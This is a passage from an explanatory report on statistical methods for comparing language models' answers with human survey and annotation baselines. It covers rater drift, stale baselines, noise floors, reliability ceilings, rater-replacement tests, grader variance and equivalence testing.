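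Averages can also hide individual changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an image labeller who improved at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session and then declined before partly recovering. The researchers chose this person because of the pattern, so the example doesn't show how common it is. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying. One of them judged 5.6% of the items from recent papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day. The items came in random order, so the shift affected the overall rate more than comparisons between groups of items.

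Raters who work under the same conditions may also change their judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that distressing work may shift what raters reward in a chatbot's replies. They note that preference datasets usually lack the information needed to test this, such as what raters had seen before and how long they had worked.

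An evaluator could run the missing experiment by recruiting 200 people and having a random half rate 300 practice items before everyone rates the same 50. If the share of items a person calls offensive has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across people, the difference between the two halves' average shares would have a standard error of about 2 points. The evaluator would need to keep nearly everyone until the end, since dropout during the practice items would undo the random assignment.

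### When a baseline gets old

Opinions also change over time, whether or not people are surveyed. The mind-attribution study by Kim and colleagues used human answers from 2023, and some of those answers are probably more outdated than others. Beliefs about whether a cheetah has emotions are unlikely to have changed much in three years, but many people have since gained experience with chatbots, which may have changed their views on how far chatbots have minds, intentions and feelings. The Pew polls discussed earlier suggest that Americans have grown more worried about AI since 2021, but they don't show whether people now attribute more or less mind to it.

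If opinion moves steadily by 3 points a year, a three-year-old baseline is 9 points out of date, however many people answered. A baseline from 2023 would then make a model that matches today's public look 9 points off and one that matches the public of 2023 look perfect. Evaluators can check for this by asking a new sample some of the old questions, with the same wording, mode and recruitment. On the study's scale from 0 to 10, if answers have a standard deviation of 3, two samples of 500 people each would be enough to detect a change of about 0.4 points or more, before allowing for weighting.

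### When a model may have seen the results

Published results can also end up in a model's training data, so a model that seems to understand the public may be recalling them, as in the tests of simulated respondents. Recall could explain why the models in Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's study beat a simple program more consistently on a public survey than on an unpublished one, although the surveys covered different topics.

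For a cleaner test, an evaluator could randomly divide 200 new questions into two halves, publish the human answers to one half and keep the others private. Later models should do equally well on both halves unless they have learned from the published answers. If a model's distance from people has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 0.02, so the test could detect an advantage of about 0.04. The private answers would stop being useful if they leaked, and other researchers would have to trust the evaluator's account of them.

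Recall of published poll results matters most when the evaluator asks a model to estimate public opinion. A model asked for its own view may have memorized the poll result and still answer differently. But if its developer has trained it to match published polls, a good score on those polls is weak evidence of how it would answer a new question.

### Fresh people and fresh questions

The simplest remedy for conditioning is to recruit new people, but they are usually a small part of a panel. Pew recruited about once a year, and its 2020 recruits made up only 9% of active members that autumn. If earlier surveys lower experienced members' average answer by 6 points, making 9% of the panel newcomers reduces the error by only about half a point. New recruits are more useful for measuring conditioning, provided the pollster can separate its effect from those of dropout and changes in recruitment.

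Rotation means replacing people on a schedule, as the General Social Survey does after three interviews. Rating projects can also rotate people between topics or limit how much each person does. With a cap of 100 items per person, 9,000 ratings require at least 90 raters, so the result depends less on a few people's habits. But this requires more training and gives each rater less practice. It is therefore a poor choice for finding dangerous chemical advice, which requires experienced raters, but a sensible one for learning what the public finds offensive.

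With almost no effort, an evaluator can record the order and time of every rating, how many items the rater had already completed, and any feedback the rater had received. These records make it possible to at least look for drift. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* did this for an Austrian panel that had no separate sample of newcomers, by relating answer quality to the number of waves people had completed, up to 23. Such a comparison can mislead, because people who stay for 23 waves may have been more careful from the start. Regular audits help with errors that all raters share. *Annotating the Annotators* (D'Auria, Moro and colleagues, 2025) found, in a project on propaganda techniques, that agreement between raters was a poor guide to correctness and that expert feedback fixed some kinds of error better than others.

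All these comparisons need people unchanged by the experience being studied. A pollster can find someone who has never joined a panel, but it is becoming much harder to find someone whose opinions AI hasn't influenced. Even people who never use a chatbot read text that chatbots wrote and talk to people who use them. Suppose a chatbot endorses some view 70% of the time, and the share of the public holding that view has risen from 40% in 2023 to 50% now. The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. People may have picked up the view from chatbots or changed their minds for unrelated reasons.

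We can't tell which from the 2023 baseline, because much else has happened since. Current non-users are a poor comparison group because they differed from users to begin with. Researchers could randomly ask some people to avoid chatbots for a month, but this would miss any earlier influence and any that reaches people through others. A new, well-drawn sample would still describe today's public correctly. But if chatbots helped form the public's opinions, agreement between the two is no longer independent evidence that chatbots reflect what people think.

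## How should the distance between a model and people be measured?

Even if a baseline's respondents were well chosen and answered honestly, a model that matched public opinion exactly would still differ from their answers because of sampling error. Whether a small distance shows that a model is slightly wrong therefore depends on how many people answered.

### The distance a perfect model still shows

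Total variation distance is the easiest measure to work with here. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares, which equals the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two sets to match. If people split 40/30/20/10 over four options and a model splits evenly, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40, so the distance is 20 points, or 0.2. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, total variation distance ignores the order of the options.

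Now suppose the four options are equally popular in the population, and an evaluator asks 100 people at random. They might split 30/27/24/19. A model that answers 25/25/25/25, exactly like the population, is then at a distance of 0.07, which is about the average result. Each share has a standard error of 4.3 points, and chance errors average about 0.8 standard errors, or 3.5 points. Four of them add up to about 13.8 points, and half of that is 6.9. This distance is called the noise floor, and in general

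noise floor ≈ ½ × √(2/(πn)) × (sum of √(p(1 − p)) over all options)

where n is the number of people and p is each option's share. With 1,000 people the floor in the example falls to 0.02, and with 20 it rises to 0.15. If weighting cuts the effective sample size from 100 to 75, the floor is 0.08.

Evaluators can also estimate the floor from the data. They can split the respondents at random and measure the distance between the two halves. Each half has only half the people, and both halves are noisy, so this distance is about twice the floor for the whole sample. Alternatively, they can draw many new samples of the same size from the respondents, with replacement, and average their distances from the original sample. If each rater supplied many ratings, evaluators should draw raters, keeping all of each rater's ratings together, instead of drawing single ratings.

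The floor matters most for small groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) asked eight models to predict how groups of people answered 15 surveys from Pew's American Trends Panel. A single survey includes roughly thirty Black Republicans, so the floor for that group is about 0.13 on a question with four equally popular options. The table shows the average distances for groups defined by one, two or three traits.

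| Traits | Between random halves of the group | Between GPT-4o-mini and the group |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.269 |

Human data become noisier as groups become more specific, which can make a model seem to get worse. Rare combinations such as Republican atheists had an average distance of 0.277, but 0.099 of that was expected noise, and the remaining 0.178 was lower than the error for typical groups. Without subtracting the noise, the researchers would have wrongly reported that these groups were especially hard to simulate.

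Subtracting the floor corrects the distance only approximately. If people are evenly split on a yes-or-no question and a model answers yes 70% of the time, the true distance is 0.2. With 100 respondents the floor is 0.04, but the measured distance still averages 0.2, because chance raises it as often as it lowers it. Subtracting the floor gives 0.16, which is too low. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using squared differences. Chance adds p(1 − p)/n to the average squared difference, here 0.0025, so subtracting that amount gives the correct squared distance on average. Alternatively, evaluators can add matching noise to the model's answers. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) did this for ratings of emotion words and found that every model still placed the emotions further apart than people did.

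The model's answers can be a small sample too. According to *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), if the true split is even, 500 independent yes-or-no answers would miss it by 1.8 percentage points on average. But many of the paper's 500 simulated respondents shared a prompt. One set had only 57 distinct prompts, which raises the average error to 5.3 points.

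None of these corrections removes bias from the baseline.

### Countries as a yardstick

A distance well above the noise floor may still not be large, so evaluators need another yardstick to judge its size. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, used the differences between countries. Libovický reworded 143 questions from the World Values Survey so that models would answer them, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answered in English, German and Czech. Libovický compared their answers with those of people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

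The main measure was the mean squared difference. It puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's score and a country's average, and averages the squares over all questions. Between pairs of countries, it ranged from 0.009 for the US and the UK to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. Taking square roots gives typical gaps of about a tenth and a quarter of the scale.

Libovický varied whether the model gave only a score or reasoned first. He also varied whether it always chose the most likely next word (greedy decoding) or drew words at random according to their probabilities (sampling), as chatbots usually do. The table gives the distances from the US public for English prompts.

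| Model and prompt | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, score only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| LLaMA 3, score only | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| EuroLLM, score only | 0.165 | 0.059 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5, score only | 0.082 | 0.074 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 |

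When Mistral reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers, it was as close to Americans as the British are to the Czechs (a distance of 0.022). With the same prompt and greedy decoding, it was more than twice as far from Americans as Germans are from Iranians. Libovický recommends reasoning prompts and at least 100 samples, whereas most earlier studies used between 1 and 10. The advice on sampling is consistent with every row of the results, but reasoning first doubled EuroLLM's distance when Libovický sampled its answers.

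The choice of measure mattered as well. Libovický also calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises sharply when one distribution gives almost no probability to an option that is common in the other. For LLaMA 3 with the score-only prompt, sampling lowered the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but raised the divergence from 1.71 to 2.99, so an evaluator could accurately report either that sampling brought the model closer to Americans or that it moved the model further away.

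Both measures treat each question separately, so they miss how answers to different questions are related. People who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for each country and across repeated conversations for each model, and then measured the distance between the resulting tables. The two most different countries, the US and Iran, were 0.95 apart. Mistral with reasoning and sampling, which was closest to Americans on average answers, was 1.62 from them. Its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are, so knowing one would let you predict most of the others.

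Some of this gap may come from the method. A correlation based on 100 conversations has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with 0.02 for the 2,596 Americans in the survey, and this noise increases the distance. The noise probably can't explain Mistral's result, because LLaMA 3's score-only answers were less strongly correlated than Americans' answers. The models also answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so a high score early on may have led to more high scores. The comparison with people also isn't quite fair to the models, because people in every country answered the original questions, while the models answered reworded ones.

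These four models are far too old and small to show how close today's models are to any public. The study still shows that the measured distance can depend more on the evaluator's settings than on the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found the same with larger models, using the similarity score of Santurkar and colleagues. For the five models in their main results, the average score was 64% when they sampled five answers per question and 80% when they asked the model to state the percentages. The small OLMo 2 model ranked first with sampled answers and last with stated percentages. Part of the difference is noise, since five answers from an evenly split model miss a 50/50 split by 19 points on average.

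### What unreliable ratings do to a correlation

Instead of a distance, evaluators often report a correlation, such as the one between a model's harmfulness scores for a set of posts and people's average ratings of them. Noise in the ratings limits how high this correlation can be. If each average depends partly on who happened to rate the post, even a model that gave every post the population's true average wouldn't predict the observed averages perfectly.

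To estimate the ceiling, the evaluator splits each item's raters at random into two groups and correlates the groups' averages across items. If this correlation is r, then

reliability of the full averages = 2r/(1 + r)

highest possible correlation = √reliability

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applied this to ratings of how safe places look in images. The halves correlated at 0.356, so the reliability was 0.525 and the ceiling a little over 0.7. The study also estimated the reliability of a single rating at 0.138, from which one can calculate the ceiling for other numbers of raters:

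| Ratings per image | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.97 |

With three ratings per item, which is common in large projects, a perfect model would score 0.57 on this task. A model that scored 0.5 would look very good compared with that ceiling, though its score would look mediocre on its own.

The same idea applies to survey results. Bafna and colleagues split their Baltimore respondents in half 1,000 times and checked how similarly the two halves ranked the 22 new questions. For average answers, the halves correlated at 0.98 and the model's predictions at only 0.71, so nearly all of the shortfall was the model's error. The sample included just 51 unemployed people, and for differences between them and full-time workers, the halves correlated at 0.55. The model's predictions correlated with one half almost as well, at 0.51, as the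 other half did.

Noise in the baseline adds to the measured differences between cultures, so a model that reproduces only the real differences can seem to understate them. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found an average ceiling of 0.90, so about a fifth of the variation between societies in the survey averages was noise (1 − 0.9²). The researchers corrected for this by keeping only the variation that two random halves of the respondents shared.

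Some evaluators divide the observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate what the correlation would be with perfect ratings. This is reasonable when the ceiling is high and well measured, but with few items or raters the result can exceed 1. A high ceiling also doesn't mean the raters are right, since a bias they share can raise it.

### Could a model replace one of the raters?

When people disagree, an evaluator can compare the model's agreement with people to their agreement with one another. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, describe two earlier tests based on this idea. ALT-TEST sets aside each rater in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining raters about as well as that person does. The Statistical Turing Test replaces one rater's labels with the model's and checks whether agreement in the group stays about the same. Both require the same people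 to rate every item, which is rare in crowdwork. Omar and colleagues' own test does not:

1. Draw a random set of items, with replacement, and three human ratings for each.
2. Replace one of the three ratings with the model's.
3. Compare the agreement among the three ratings before and after, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if agreement falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

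By default, the margin is 10% of human disagreement. If people's agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so agreement after the replacement has to stay above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each could use its best prompt. The result depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on one dataset, and none passed on several others. One dataset had independent correct labels. On that dataset, of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

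The test suits tasks with one right answer per item better than opinions, because it rewards agreement. If 70% of people give each post one label and 30% give it the other, two people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always gives the majority's label agrees with a person 70% of the time. That model would pass easily without ever giving the minority's label. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version that fails a model if it raises agreement by more than the margin, and another that tests each group of raters separately. The second version needs at least three ratings per item from each group, which few datasets have.

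Very low human agreement also makes the result hard to interpret, because the margin grows with disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below 0.2. Even a clear pass supports replacing only one of three raters. If the same model replaced all three, its ratings would agree perfectly whether or not they were right.

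### Errors from prompts, graders and settings

Messing's total evaluation error, mentioned earlier, adds the variation from prompts, AI graders and settings to the usual margin of error. In simplified form,

variance of a score = item variance/items + grader variance/graders + prompt variance/prompts + interactions

More items shrink only the first term and some of the interactions. Suppose scores vary between items with a standard deviation of 40 points, and average scores vary between equally suitable graders with a standard deviation of 3. An evaluator who uses one grader and calculates the usual 95% interval gets these results:

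| Items | Usual standard error | Full standard error | Intervals that contain the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 5.0 points | 88% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 points | 3.2 points | 46% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 3.0 points | 20% |

With more data, the interval narrows around the score this grader would give, rather than the average over suitable graders. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. The usual intervals contained the true value less often as the sample grew, while the corrected ones contained it 95% of the time.

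Messing recommends a small pilot that varies all the choices to find out which ones matter. On a safety test with 141 items, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance, disagreements between graders over particular items for another 17%, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, though averaging over graders doesn't remove a bias they share. Multiple-choice questions with an answer key needed no grader, and most of the variance came from the questions, so adding questions helped most.

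Messing's method averages only over choices that leave the task the same, such as rephrased prompts. Asking the model to reason before it gives a score, rather than give the score alone, may change what the evaluator is measuring, so the evaluator should report the two sets of results separately. A comparison with people also has to include the sampling error of the human baseline.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't agreement

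Suppose a model calls a reply acceptable 60% of the time, and 26 of 50 people (52%) do the same. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from −6 to 22 points, so the true gap could be large. But because the interval includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant, and an evaluator might report that the model matches people. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a small enough evaluation can't detect anything. Evaluators who treat a non-significant result as agreement therefore have an incentive to ask fewer people.

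An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses the largest gap that would be unimportant, such as 5 points. Two tests then check whether the data rule out a gap of +5 or more and a gap of −5 or less. If the data rule out both at the 5% level, the evaluator can conclude that the gap is smaller than 5 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. With 1,000 people, of whom 59% find the reply acceptable, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points and the model passes. With 50 people, it would fail even if the observed gap were zero, because the interval would extend almost 12 points either way.

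A difference can be real and still small enough to count as equivalence. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), people rated the output of two AI systems on a five-point scale. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which excluded zero but was within the chosen margin of 0.25, so the researchers concluded that the systems were equivalent. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proposes using the same test in experiments to check whether a change in conditions affects a model's answers as much as it affects people's.

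The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, so evaluators should justify it and fix it before they see the results. Otherwise, they can always find one that the model passes. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the usual disagreement between raters. It also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from the data, so it claimed only to have ruled out larger effects, not to have shown equivalence. It called one of its margins, 0.43 standard deviations, inconclusive.

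Narrow margins require large samples. If a model matches an evenly split public exactly, it needs to be compared with an effective sample of about 860 people to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 2,400 with a margin of 3. The test also ignores bias in the baseline. Pew's opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average in 2021, so a model could pass with a 5-point margin against such a sample and still be more than 10 points from the public.

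### What a report should state

For readers to check a comparison, its report needs to state:

- the target population, how the evaluator recruited and weighted the respondents, and the effective sample size for every group it compares;
- for ratings, how many people rated each item and how many items each person rated;
- the exact text that people and the model received, and what happened to "don't know" answers and refusals;
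- the model's version, prompts and settings, the number of answers sampled per question, and any other model that sorted or graded them;
- the formula for the distance, with the noise floor or ceiling for the same questions and groups;
- the distance between two human groups on those questions, as a yardstick;
- which sources of variation the margin of error covers;
- for a claim of agreement, the equivalence margin, the reason for it and when the evaluator chose it;
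- the human and model shares for every question, so that readers can try a different measure.
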